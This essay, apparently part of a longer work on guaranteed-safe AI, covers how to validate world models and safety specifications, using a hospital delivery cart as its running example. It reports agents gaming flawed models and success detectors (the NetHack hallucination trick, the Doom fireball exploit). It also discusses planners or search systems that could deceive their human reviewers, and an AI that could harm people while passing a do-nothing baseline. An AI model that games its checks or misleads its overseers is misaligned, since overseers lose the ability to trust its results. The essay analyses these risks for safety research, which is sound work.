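Euler's method can add energy to a simulated weight on a spring when nothing is pushing it. If the spring's natural frequency is ω and each time step lasts h, the method multiplies the energy by 1 + (ωh)² at every step. After 100 steps, the energy of a slow spring with ωh = 0.001 is wrong by about 0.01 percent, while that of a fast spring with ωh = 0.1 grows to 2.7 times its starting value. A tester who tries only slow movements won't notice the error, but a search that rewards speed will favour the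 fast movements, where the error is large.

A verifier using the same simulator would have approved the floating tiers. Collections of such cases don't show how often this happens, because researchers rarely write up runs in which nothing odd occurred.

Learned models can lack constraints too. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a neural network to imitate a level of the video game Doom in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation. In early experiments, the agent found movements that stopped the monsters from shooting or put out fireballs as they formed, which no movement can do in the real game.

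Ha and Schmidhuber could make the imitation more or less random by changing a setting called the temperature. The table gives the average number of time steps that agents survived, out of a maximum of 2,100:

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

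An agent that acted at random survived 210 steps in the real game, so the agent with a nearly perfect score in the model had learned nothing useful. At the lowest temperature, the model's monsters never fired whatever the agent did, so the agent's high score was due more to this than to its skill. Anyone who knew the game would have noticed the missing fireballs after watching the model for a minute.

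### When a wrong model leads to wrong choices

*RENEW* (2026) uses the term *model exploitation* for when a policy gets high scores from transitions that a learned model gets wrong, so the scores don't carry over to reality. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model safe, even if it has errors, if it doesn't invert the true ordering of policies. By that definition, a solar simulator can allow floating tiers as long as they don't cause it to rank a worse design above a better one.

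Ranking policies correctly is a reasonable standard for a model used to choose between them, but it's too weak for a safety certificate. Suppose a hospital accepts a collision risk of at most 0.001 per trip, and the true risks on two routes are 0.005 and 0.002. A model that estimates these risks as 0.0005 and 0.0002 ranks the routes correctly, but both routes pass the check even though their true risks are above the limit.

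Planners don't always exploit errors in their models. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), a planner swinging a simulated two-link pendulum upright received rewards close to those it had predicted with a learned model. The paper suggests this is because the planner looks only a short way ahead and replans at every step. That doesn't help much with a proof about a whole delivery, which has to cover a longer period.

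### Accurate parts that combine unexpectedly

Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that Klissarov and colleagues trained to play NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987. Its task was to reach the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. The researchers watched the agent play after it had succeeded in 40 percent of games, where earlier methods had often failed.

The agent spent the whole game on the first level, hunting for a monster called a yellow mould. Eating the mould makes the player hallucinate, so that every monster looks like a different one each turn. Eventually a monster next to the agent would look like the Oracle. The success detector only checked whether the Oracle's symbol was beside the player, so it recorded a win.

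The rule about moulds really is in NetHack, and the check works for any player who isn't hallucinating. A reviewer who read the rule and the check separately could easily have approved both.

The hospital could have the same problem. Suppose its lifts go to the ground floor and open when the fire alarm sounds, and the cart leaves a lift whenever the doors open. Both rules describe the equipment accurately, but together they mean that a cart full of morphine can end up in a lobby during an evacuation. If nothing in the building would prevent this, the surprising trajectory could really happen, and the hospital is lucky to have found it in a model. If a gate would stop the cart, the model is missing a constraint.

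### Models that allow too much on purpose

Designers who want a sound abstraction deliberately accept some unrealistic trajectories, such as the visiting-hour crowds at three in the morning. A nurse might find those crowds very surprising, but the designers don't have to remove them. The crowds can't make a dangerous plan pass the check, though they may cause it to reject a good one.

The model with the crowds and the model without the fire door both allow something impossible, but only the first also allows what the cart will really find, an empty corridor. The model without the door allows only arrival at the ward. It leaves out the possibility that the cart gets stuck at a closed door while a patient waits for antibiotics, so a proof that the medicine arrives doesn't guarantee that it really will. A surprising trajectory is therefore a reason to check whether the model also allows what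 would really happen.

The Doom experiment shows a looser version of the same trade-off. A higher temperature made the simulated fireballs less predictable than real ones, and agents trained at a temperature of 1.15 did best in the real game. At 1.30, the simulated game was so hard that the agents learned less. Unlike a sound abstraction, extra randomness doesn't guarantee that the model includes everything the real game can do.

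### Consequences nobody had worked out

People can also know all the relevant facts and miss what follows from them. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) distinguishes this problem from having a different model of the task than the planner does. People with a different model need the facts they are missing, while those who have the right model but less computing power than the planner need help with the reasoning.

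The physicist Mario Krenn had this experience in 2014, as he told Dharna and colleagues. He had written a program that assembled virtual experiments from the optical equipment in his laboratory and calculated the quantum state each would produce. He was looking for complex forms of entanglement, in which the properties of several photons are linked. He gave the program two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons entangled in three dimensions, and assumed it could reach at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions.

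A week later, the program had found a state with ten dimensions. Krenn had expected each crystal to produce one pair of photons. In the program's design, either the first crystal produced all the photons or the second did, and quantum mechanics left both possibilities open, which provided something more to entangle. After days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, Krenn realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from a famous experiment of the early 1990s. Capping the simulator at nine dimensions in response to the surprise would have added an error to a correct model.

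### Surprising facts and surprising strategies

In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line of the board. Go players learn to play that kind of move only on the third or fourth line. Some thought the operator had placed the stone by mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

The move surprised people because they had been wrong about which moves are good. The rules of Go did not need revising, and anyone could see that the move was legal and what the board would look like afterwards. It is much harder to work out from the rules which moves are good.

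A reviewer can often separate surprising facts from surprising strategies by checking, for each step of a trajectory, whether that action in that state could lead to the next state. Every step passes in AlphaGo's game and in the laundry-lift plan, so the surprise is in the strategy and isn't by itself evidence against the model. The corridor plan fails this check at the fire door, so the surprise there is about a fact.

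A surprising strategy can still be a sign that the model leaves something out. Dharna and colleagues describe an AI controller that learned to hold plasma steady in a type of fusion reactor called a tokamak by adjusting the reactor's magnetic coils. On the real machine, it succeeded partly by using coils that engineers had installed for another purpose. The physicists were amazed that this worked, but they asked the team not to do it again because it put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that they feared something would break.

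Every step was physically possible, but the engineers had a good reason not to use those coils this way, and the controller had no information about that reason. So when a planner departs from usual practice, someone should find out the reason for the practice, which might be, for example, that the laundry lift gets stuck between floors twice a week.

### Measuring surprise

The simplest measure of surprise is improbability. If an informed person would give trajectory τ the probability P_H(τ), its *surprisal* in bits is

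S(τ) = −log₂ P_H(τ).

An event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a one-in-a-million event has about 20 bits. But this measure can mislead for long trajectories. Suppose the cart makes twenty trips, and the staff think it is equally likely to take the corridor or the lift each time. Any exact sequence of choices then has a probability of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, so even an ordinary day has a surprisal of 20 bits.

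*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book from Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, describes a formulation that can avoid this problem. An observer compares their own model with a vague alternative that stands for "something I haven't thought of" and spreads its probability widely. Behaviour counts as surprising if it makes the observer switch to the alternative.

Suppose the staff start out 99 percent sure of their own model, and the alternative gives four possible outcomes equal probability at each step. The alternative gives the twenty ordinary trips a probability of 4⁻²⁰, far lower than the 2⁻²⁰ under the staff's model, so those trips make the staff even surer of their own model. Now suppose they start again at 99 percent and the cart appears to pass through a steel door. Their model gives this a probability of one in a million and the alternative gives it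 one in four, so their confidence in their own model falls to about 0.04 percent.

Finding out what people expect is difficult. The book observes that when a robot is only moving around, researchers can assume people expect it to go in a straight line. Tasks with many kinds of action have no such obvious default. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes one method, in which researchers ask people to annotate plans and then train a regression model to predict how far a new plan is from their expectations.

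### Explicability and model reconciliation

Planning researchers call a plan *explicable* if it is close to what the observer expects. The book from Kambhampati's group scores a plan π by its distance D from the nearest plan in the set Π_H of expected plans:

E(π) ∝ max −D(π, π′), over all π′ in Π_H.

Suppose the distance D counts the actions that are in one plan but not the other. The staff expect the cart to load, take either the corridor or the service lift, and unload. The laundry-lift plan replaces one of these actions with two others, going to the basement and taking the laundry lift, so its distance is 3. If the staff made their list without thinking about the time of day, the corridor plan has a distance of 0, so the score flags only the laundry-lift plan, even though that plan works and the corridor plan doesn't.

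*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) uses a definition that handles this case better. It compares the plan's cost in the human's own model with the cost of the best plan in that model. A plan that doesn't reach its goal in the human's model has infinite cost, so the corridor plan is as inexplicable as possible to a porter whose model includes the closed door.

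An agent could use such a score to choose only plans that people expect. The cart would then avoid both the fire door and the laundry lift. This may be a sensible precaution, but it rules out some good plans, and the fire door would still be missing from the model.

Chakraborti and colleagues instead propose *model reconciliation*, in which the robot gives the person the facts that make its plan look sensible. Their example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this expects Fetch to pick up a block, move and put the block down, and wonders why it tucks in its arm before moving. The shortest sufficient explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm.

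A short explanation may stop being enough when the person learns more. If they later learn that moving also requires crouching, they will wonder why the plan has no separate crouching step, because they don't know that tucking the arm also lowers the body. A more robust explanation includes both facts from the start.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested this on standard planning problems by deleting parts of the robot's model to create an artificial "human" model. In a block-stacking task with ten differences between the models, two or three facts were enough to explain each plan. In one problem, finding such facts took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

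Their method assumes that the robot's model is correct and that the human's model is known. Reviewers can't assume that a world model is correct when that is what they are checking, but they can treat the explanation as a claim to check. The explanation for the corridor plan is that nothing blocks the corridor at 2 a.m., which the porter knows is false. The explanation for the laundry-lift plan is that the lift runs at night and the cart fits inside, which someone can test. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for this kind of exchange, in which the person may get the robot's model changed instead of accepting the explanation.

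They also warn that a planner could deceive people if it were allowed to give explanations that contradict its own model. Even a planner whose explanations match its model will give a false one if the model is wrong. The hospital should therefore send someone to try the laundry lift, even if the explanation has convinced the staff.

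## Searching for surprising trajectories to find errors in the model

The planner found the fire-door and laundry-lift trajectories while searching for ways to deliver antibiotics. Davidad wanted AI services to search for such trajectories deliberately, and he wrote in a 2022 post that the human work would become "something more like code review and natural-language feedback". The post describes the search in one sentence, so the details below come mostly from existing tools and experiments.

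### Running the search

At the hospital, the procedure could go like this:

1. An AI system proposes a trajectory that it expects the staff to disbelieve, such as the cart driving the length of the corridor at 2 a.m.
2. A separate program confirms that the current model allows every step, so the AI system can't simply make something up.
3. The system groups similar trajectories and describes one from each group in plain language, including the time and place.
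4. A porter, a nurse and an engineer each say, without consulting the others, whether it could happen and, if not, what would prevent it. The porter answers that the fire door is closed at night.
5. Someone checks this by looking at the door, consulting records or running a more detailed model.
6. If the porter is right, a modeller adds the door. If the staff were wrong, as with the laundry lift, the modeller leaves the model alone. The same goes for trajectories that the designers allowed on purpose to keep the model sound.
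7. The hospital saves the case as a regression test, which it runs again after every change to the model. Here the test has two parts: the model must forbid driving through the closed door, and it must allow the cart to get stuck there.

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a tool that uses a similar loop to check formal versions of company policies. The tool generates a scenario that the rules allow. If the user clicks thumbs up to confirm that the scenario could really happen, the tool saves it as a test to check that future versions of the rules still allow it. The scenario might instead be wrong, such as an employee qualifying for parental leave after three months when the company requires twelve. The user can then click thumbs down and explain why, and the tool works out rule changes that would prevent the scenario.

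That tool treats the user's answer as final, which is reasonable for a leave policy because the company decides the policy. But the staff don't decide what the hospital's equipment can do, so the procedure needs step 5.

People correct many of their mistakes when they can experiment. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played ARC-AGI-3 games. Across 144 recordings, players accepted 15 wrong conclusions about how a game worked and later corrected 11. One player planned to position an orange object and then move a yellow one, but discovered that moving the yellow object moved the orange one too. AI agents reached 593 wrong conclusions in their 119 successful runs and corrected 451. The agents wrote down more of their reasoning, which made their errors easier to count.

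Once an experiment shows that the model is wrong, the next step is to find the faulty part. *OPINE-World* compares predictions with observations one property at a time. If only an object's position is wrong, the system first examines the rule for that position, which may lack a condition such as "blocked on the right". The missing fire door is the same kind of error.

A repair can also break something else. *PatchWorld* (2026) has a language model rewrite a faulty program after seeing up to 16 counterexamples, and accepts the new version only if it reproduces recorded events better. An overall score can improve even when one case gets worse, so a hospital should require every saved case to still pass. In one game that Lehmann and colleagues describe, the agent added a missing transition to its model, and the repaired model then matched all 168 recorded transitions that the agent tested.

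Nobody appears to have tried the whole procedure on a large model. In May 2026, Ammann's thesis still listed auditing by "surfacing edge cases, counterexamples, hidden assumptions" among the capabilities that the programme wanted someone to develop.

### Falsification and stress testing

A model with ten options at each of twenty steps allows 10²⁰ trajectories, so the search needs some guidance. Engineers already have methods for finding rare failures in simulations, and a modeller could adapt them to look for surprising trajectories.

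*Falsification* searches for a run in which a cyber-physical system (software that controls physical equipment) breaks a requirement. A score called *robustness* measures how far a run is from breaking the requirement, and is negative if the run breaks it. An optimiser varies the conditions to find runs with lower scores.

For example, the hospital's cart needs 0.95 seconds and 0.86 metres to stop. Suppose its sensors detect a visitor two metres away who is walking towards it at w metres per second. When the cart stops, the gap between them in metres is

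2 − 0.86 − 0.95w.

The gap is 1.14 metres if the visitor stands still and 0.19 metres at a slow walk of 1 metre per second. Both runs are safe, but the gap is smaller when the visitor moves faster. The optimiser therefore tries 1.3 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace, and gets −0.10, meaning the cart hits the visitor before it can stop. A tester who recorded only "pass" or "fail" would have had two passes from the first two runs and no indication of what to try next.

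*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure. Its developers first used it on ACAS X, the successor to the TCAS collision-avoidance system. A reinforcement-learning agent controls everything the simulation would normally leave to chance, such as sensor noise and what bystanders do. It receives a reward for causing a failure and a penalty for each improbable event, with the penalty based on the logarithm of the event's probability.

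Suppose the cart will hit someone if its sensor fails five times in a row (probability 0.01 each time), or if a visitor stops suddenly (0.02) on a wet floor (0.05). If these events are independent, the two collisions have probabilities of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻³, so the agent learns to report the collision on the wet floor.

An adversarial modeller would want trajectories that are likely according to the model but unlikely according to people. One possible score is

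log₂ P_M(τ) − log₂ P_H(τ),

where P_M(τ) is the model's probability for trajectory τ and P_H(τ) is the staff's. An ordinary day of twenty trips by corridor or lift scores zero if the model and the staff both consider the two routes equally likely. The trip through the closed fire door scores about 20 bits, because the model treats it as nearly certain and the porter gives it perhaps one chance in a million. P_H would probably have to come from a system trained to predict the staff's expectations, so the search would also find trajectories for which that prediction is wrong.

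Testers can also narrow the search to situations of interest. Scenic is a programming language for describing scenes with random elements. A tester could specify a visitor within a metre of a doorway, facing away from the cart, with a linen trolley blocking part of the corridor. VerifAI, a toolkit that works with Scenic, draws scenes from this description, runs them in a simulator and uses the scores to choose further scenes. It also keeps a table of failures, which may show that most involve a trolley on the left. But the scenes contain only what the tester and the simulator's designers thought to include, so neither tool would have added the fire door.

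### Refining a model with counterexamples

*Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* starts with a very simple model and adds detail only where a proof needs it. Suppose a detailed model of the cart records its battery charge as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each one-way trip uses 30 points, and the cart recharges fully whenever it returns to the pharmacy. The hospital wants a proof that the battery never runs out in the corridor.

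1. The tool begins with a model that ignores the charge, so the battery might run out on any trip.
2. The verifier finds a counterexample in which the cart leaves the pharmacy and its battery runs out.
3. The tool replays this in the detailed model. The cart leaves with 100 points and arrives with 70, so the counterexample is *spurious*, meaning that only the simple model allows it.
4. The tool adds the fact that rules it out, which is whether the charge is at least 30.
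5. The verifier finds another counterexample, this time on the way back, because a cart that set out with at least 30 points might have none left at the ward. This is spurious too, so the tool adds whether the charge is at least 60.
6. The proof now succeeds. A cart that leaves the pharmacy with at least 60 points reaches the ward with at least 30, which is enough to return and recharge.

The final model has three levels of charge instead of 101, and its proof also holds in the detailed model. If an old battery held only 50 points, it would also run out on the way back in the replay, and the hospital would have found a real problem.

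This method can run without people because the detailed model can be used to check whether each surprising trajectory is possible. An adversarial modeller usually has no such model, so somebody has to check the actual corridor. The repairs also differ. Refinement only removes impossible trajectories from a model that already allows everything the detailed one can do. When the hospital adds the fire door to its model, it also has to add the trajectory in which the cart gets stuck.

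### How well people judge what they see

The search is useful only if people notice that something is wrong. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people rules for how robots may move in a simple game of capture the flag. The rules were written in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for requirements about how quantities change over time. Participants had to decide whether all plans that obeyed the rules would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey them.

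Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. When the rules allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking after finding one winning plan. Presenting the rules in English or as a decision tree made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

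Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, ran a follow-up with 55 people. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50 percent accuracy, and participants averaged 65 percent. Some participants first had to construct either three winning trajectories or a losing one. They took about twice as long but were not significantly more accurate. One participant did an adversarial search by hand, imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could automatically show reviewers edge cases, but they did not test this.

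Judging one trajectory should be easier than judging everything that a set of rules allows. *Grounded Language Design for Lightweight Diagramming for Formal Methods* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 40 people saw diagrams of a tic-tac-toe board and a face, including faulty versions of each. When the layout matched the subject, 71 percent of those who gave a verdict spotted the faulty version and explained the fault, compared with 43 percent when the diagram was a generic one of boxes and arrows. Presentation therefore matters a lot, but even with the better diagrams, more than a quarter failed to spot or explain the fault in a familiar subject.

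A picture designed for normal cases can also hide abnormal ones. Prasad and colleagues describe a model of a classic puzzle in which five philosophers share forks around a table. The model mistakenly allowed a sixth fork, but an expert's custom picture of the model didn't show it. A hospital map that draws each cart only once would hide a trajectory in which the same cart is in two places.

Showing reviewers the formulas instead is unlikely to work well. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) tested 29 researchers who already knew linear temporal logic, a widely used language for statements about the order of events. The participants got 15 percent of translations from formulas into English wrong, and 28 percent in the other direction. A common mistake was to think that "x until y" can hold even if y never happens, when it requires y to happen eventually.

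A commenter on davidad's proposal asked how people could review large formal descriptions when they judge even a few hundred lines badly. In reply, davidad said that Google's code is highly reliable and that at least three people have reviewed each line. But Google can also run its code and see what happens, which is much harder for a model of a hospital. He hoped that AI assistants would help too, but warned that reading their output can't replace understanding the model.

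### What the search misses

Many errors produce trajectories that look normal. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examines learned robot models that don't respond enough to the difference between actions that succeed and actions that fail. When such a model wrongly predicts that a robot will pick up a cup, the prediction looks plausible to anyone watching. The paper's remedy is to replay demonstrations with altered actions, verify by execution which ones fail, and train the model on the results. This made the models better at distinguishing success from failure. The paper notes that a model that becomes less optimistic isn't necessarily fixed, since it could just be predicting failure more often.

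A single trajectory also can't show that a probability is wrong. If the model assigns a collision a probability of 0.001 and the true probability is 0.01, the staff will agree that a collision could happen and move on. They might notice the error if the system instead showed them how many collisions the model predicts in a year.

The search can't directly show the staff any events that the model wrongly forbids, such as a visitor getting into the lift with the cart. To find these, the hospital can ask people what they expect to happen and check whether the model allows it. It can also show them examples of what the model forbids. *Applying Cognitive Principles to Model-Finding Output* (Dyer, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) found that such negative examples can help people understand a model.

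An AI system can supply some of the expectations. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases*, Cunha and Macedo (2025) had GPT-5 write examples for 43 requirements, such as "only students can be enrolled in courses". Half of the examples were supposed to satisfy the requirement and half to violate it. They then used the examples to test thousands of incorrect formal versions of the requirements written by people, many of them students. The tests missed 38 percent of the incorrect versions on average with one example of each kind, and 6 percent with five of each.

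However, an AI that searches for errors may make the same mistakes as the modeller. One requirement was that professors cannot teach their colleagues, where "colleagues" meant professors who teach a course together. GPT-5 interpreted the word as any other professor, as many of the students had, and repeated the mistake in all three runs that Cunha and Macedo examined.

Using a different AI system may not be enough. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) points out that different language models tend to make the same errors when they write formal specifications. It proposes having them write each specification in two languages and comparing the results. The languages have to be similar enough for correct versions to match, but different enough that the same mistake doesn't appear in both.

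Long trajectories are another problem. A day of deliveries might have 500 steps, which would take a reviewer almost an hour and a half to read at ten seconds a step. The system could cut each trajectory down to the steps that matter, but *User Evaluation Framework for Model Finding Research* found that minimal counterexamples helped people in some cases and harmed them in others. If the shortened version of the corridor trip leaves out the time, the porter has no reason to think of the fire door.

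A cautious model also produces many false alarms. Suppose the search finds 200 surprising trajectories, and 190 of them result from deliberate simplifications, such as allowing visiting-hour crowds at three in the morning. After dismissing dozens of these, the staff may dismiss the fire door trajectory too. AI could do some of the sorting. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) found that language models could flag likely faults for people to review but were not reliable enough to make the final decision.

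Finally, a searcher more capable than its judges could mislead them, because it chooses which trajectories they see and how to describe them. It could hide a serious error or persuade the staff that a correct part of the model is wrong. The hospital can reduce this risk by having a simple, fixed program write the descriptions and by running a second search with a different system. Experiments also help if people choose some of them without the searcher's advice.

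### When to stop

A search that reveals no errors doesn't prove that the model is correct, because the search may be weak or reviewers may have missed an error in a trajectory it found. Stopping when new tests reveal few additional errors isn't reliable either. In Cunha and Macedo's experiment, going from four examples of each kind to five reduced the share of missed errors only from 7.4 to 6.4 percent. Even with five of each kind, the examples caught every incorrect version for only 5 of 35 requirements.

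A better rule would estimate how many errors remain. Suppose two teams search the same model independently. One finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 12 in common. The second team found 60 percent of the first team's errors, so if it found the same share of all errors, there are 15/0.6 = 25 in total. Together the teams found 23, which leaves about two. But if both teams rely on AI systems that tend to miss the same errors, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. The estimate also leaves out errors that no reviewer would recognise.

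The hospital could also plant errors in a copy of the model and require the search to find nearly all of them, including some that produce normal-looking trajectories. The acceptable number of remaining errors depends on the model's purpose, so a model used only to schedule linen deliveries needs less searching than one used to decide when patients get their medicine. When the planner proposes a kind of plan that the search never covered, the hospital should search again around that plan before approving it.

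## Stating what counts as safe

A program can't check a requirement like "the cart must be safe" until someone translates it into statements about trajectories, using only what the model's ontology contains. This is fairly easy for collisions, much harder for harm in general, and harder still for the survival of humanity, which davidad wanted his specification to protect.

### Writing a requirement

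Suppose a shift lasts 40 steps in the hospital's twelve-state model of its medicine cart. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) as one language for specifications. In PCTL, the hospital could write

P≤0.01 [ F≤40 collision ]

This formula means that the probability of a collision within the next 40 steps is at most 0.01. F is short for "finally" and means that something happens at some point, here within 40 steps.

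The model puts the risk of each corridor trip between 0.001 and 0.004, and the proof has to hold for the whole range. Two trips have a worst-case risk of 1 − 0.996², or about 0.008, and three have about 0.012, so the cart can use the corridor only twice per shift. If the hospital could show that the risk was 0.001, the cart could make ten trips.

A cart that never leaves the pharmacy also meets this requirement. The hospital therefore needs a second one:

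P≥0.95 [ ¬collision U≤10 (at-ward ∧ medicine) ]

This means "with probability at least 0.95, the cart gets the medicine to the ward within ten steps and has no collision before then". The U is short for "until". Engineers call this a reach-avoid problem. Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI* (2025) recommends this separation between what a system should achieve and the states it must avoid. A plan that uses only the lift would fail the requirement because nobody knows how often the lift breaks down. The plan therefore has to keep the corridor as a fallback.

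Some requirements, called *hyperproperties*, can only be checked by comparing several trajectories. An example is a rule that nobody watching the cart should be able to work out which patient gets morphine. Other requirements depend on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that reward functions, the usual way to give a learning system its goal, typically can't express either kind.

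### Requirements that an agent can fully satisfy

Dalrymple and colleagues also want specifications that an agent can satisfy completely, so that it then has no incentive to keep optimising. If the cart earns a point per delivery, the planner can always gain by making the cart faster or keeping visitors out of the corridor. With a requirement of 20 deliveries per shift, the planner gains nothing by planning for more.

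For this reason, they require a specification's score to have an upper limit. A limit isn't quite enough, because a planner that maximises the probability of making 20 deliveries can keep trying to raise it from 0.9999 to 0.99999, and might still lock the visitors out to do so. If the specification instead sets a threshold such as 0.95, the planner can stop once it reaches that probability.

The pressure matters because most specifications use a proxy for what people care about. According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. If the hospital defines a collision as a press on the cart's front bumper, a plan that reverses into people passes the check. A strong planner is more likely than a weak one to find such a plan, so its specification has to be more accurate.

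### Eight levels of specification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on the same principle as world models:

- Level 0: There is no specification.
- Level 1: A pool of human judges evaluates the system by intuition.
- Level 2: The specification is in ordinary language, and a black-box AI interprets it.
- Level 3: People write formal requirements by hand for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise.
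- Level 4: The specification is a logical formula, but neural networks decide what some of its terms refer to.
- Level 5: AI writes the specification in parts, and humans audit every part.
- Level 6: People write comprehensive formal requirements by hand, with considerable effort.
- Level 7: The specification covers everything that humans might want, in every context.

The cart's two formulas are at level 3, and so are most hand-written rules about which tools a software agent may use. At level 4, the hospital could forbid the cart from approaching a distressed patient and train a network to recognise distress. The proof would then apply only to the patients whom the network labels as distressed, who may not be the ones a nurse would consider distressed.

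It can be easier to specify a whole system than its parts. Nobody can write down exactly which camera images contain a visitor, but the hospital can still require that the cart not touch visitors.

People could also try to learn a specification from human behaviour, but many different goals usually explain the same behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even unlimited data often can't determine which goal is right.

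### Deontic sufficiency and boundaries

If davidad's deontic sufficiency hypothesis is right, a specification well short of level 7 could make humanity's survival very likely. Each trajectory feature on his list has a maximum value of zero, so an agent can satisfy it completely and can't make up for a violation by doing better elsewhere.

Davidad argued that there are many possible safety specifications between a very weak requirement, such as "Don't kill everyone", and a very strong one, like a list of every principle that humanity would endorse on reflection. He only needed one in between that people could formalise. His main candidate was a rule against violating the boundaries of living beings.

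The mathematician Andrew Critch gave a definition in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). A boundary separates the inside of a living system from its surroundings, as a cell membrane, a person's skin or a national border does. Critch divides the world into four parts:

- the environment, E
- the inside of the system, V (for "viscera")
- the passive boundary, P, which the environment mainly controls, such as what a person's eyes take in
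- the active boundary, A, which the inside mainly controls, such as the movements of a person's hands

If the boundary is perfect, the environment affects the inside only through P. *Infiltration* measures how far this fails:

I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P).

Infiltration is the information that the environment provides about the system's next inside and active states (V′ and A′) beyond what the system's current state already reveals. Critch combines the values over time. A nurse who sees the cart and steps aside is responding through her passive boundary, so there is no infiltration.

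Now suppose a pump injects a patient with either a sedative or salt water, at random, and only the sedative puts the patient to sleep. The pump's contents provide one bit of information about what happens inside the patient, so infiltration is one bit. But if the pump always injects the sedative, its contents provide no information and infiltration is zero, even though the patient is injected every time. Critch introduced the measure to describe when a boundary exists. A safety specification would need something else, such as a comparison of what happens to the patient with and without the injection.

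The best argument for boundaries is that they may be less arbitrary than most human preferences. Critch's definition uses only probability and causation, so parties with very different values, or an AI with an unfamiliar ontology, might still agree on where a boundary is. Critch suspects there is a theorem to this effect but hasn't proved one. In a 2024 dialogue, *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad said he hoped to use the idea to formalise rules against harming people, disrespecting their autonomy and, most ambitiously, excluding them from cooperation.

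He also accepted that boundaries wouldn't be enough. People need clean air and water, so the specification would have to mention these separately. Kolly and Segerie report in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which davidad proofread, that a boundary rule could cover violence and pandemics but probably not cancer, which develops inside the boundary.

A system that protected every boundary would also block crossings that people consent to, such as a surgeon cutting through a patient's skin. Critch argues that a crossing isn't a violation if it follows the decision-making process of the system inside the boundary, as when two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA. Davidad wants formal "boundary protocols" for such cases but said he didn't see how to work out the mathematics.

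It is also unclear how large a crossing has to be to count. A commenter on the dialogue asked whether breathing out carbon dioxide near someone or giving them a little alcohol would count. Another problem is locating the boundaries. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests that an AI could find them by working out what causes what, but the only encouragement it reports from a researcher in that field is tentative (roughly "yeah possibly").

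Critch's definition also assumes one clock for the whole world, which davidad called "clearly inadequate". He would prefer to specify only which events can influence which others. Scott Garrabrant, whose *Cartesian frames* are a related way to separate an agent from its environment, wants to remove time from the definition.

A commenter on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023) raised a more serious objection. Suppose AI runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to run it themselves, and then stops. Everyone starves, but the AI hasn't crossed anyone's boundary. The compiler replied that if the AI had agreed to support people, breaking the agreement would be a kind of theft. That may be right, but the specification would then have to cover promises, which are harder to define than a physical boundary such as skin.

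### Defining harm

The specification could instead forbid harm directly. Dalrymple and colleagues outline a definition based on the work of Sander Beckers, Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern. It requires a causal model, a *utility* between 0 and 1 for each outcome, and a *default utility* that represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if

1. the actual outcome has a lower utility than the default, and
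2. a different event would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose a hospital visitor's default utility is 0.9. The cart causes harm if it bruises the visitor, lowering their utility to 0.6, when the visitor would have been fine if it had taken the lift. If the cart could have raised the visitor's utility to 0.95 by bringing flowers but didn't, it caused no harm, because the visitor's utility of 0.9 is not below the default.

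The default therefore settles many of the moral questions. When a cart carrying a patient's antibiotics waits for the corridor to clear, the delay may count as harm if the default is that the patient gets them on time, but it may not if the default is a hospital without carts.

A simple test of what would have happened otherwise can also fail when there are several agents. If two carts block the same fire exit, moving only one would leave it blocked, so neither counts as the cause under this test. Dalrymple and colleagues say the full definition of causation is more complicated than their outline. They consider the definition of harm a starting point and expect it to be very difficult to apply in a complex world model.

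### Comparing a plan with doing nothing

In a 2026 thesis, Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to what it would be if the agent did nothing. Suppose the chance that someone falls in the corridor overnight is between 2 and 5 percent without the cart, and the cart adds 0.1 percentage points. An absolute limit of 1 percent would reject every plan, including leaving the cart switched off, but a limit of 0.2 percentage points on the increase would let the cart work.

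The verifier has to compare the two futures under the same assumptions. If it subtracted the lowest risk without the cart (2 percent) from the highest risk with the cart (5.1 percent), it would report an increase of 3.1 points.

This works less well once people depend on the agent. "Doing nothing" could mean that the cart stays in the pharmacy or that it stops halfway through a fire door. If the baseline were an AI that did nothing from that moment on, an AI that stopped maintaining the economy would pass automatically.

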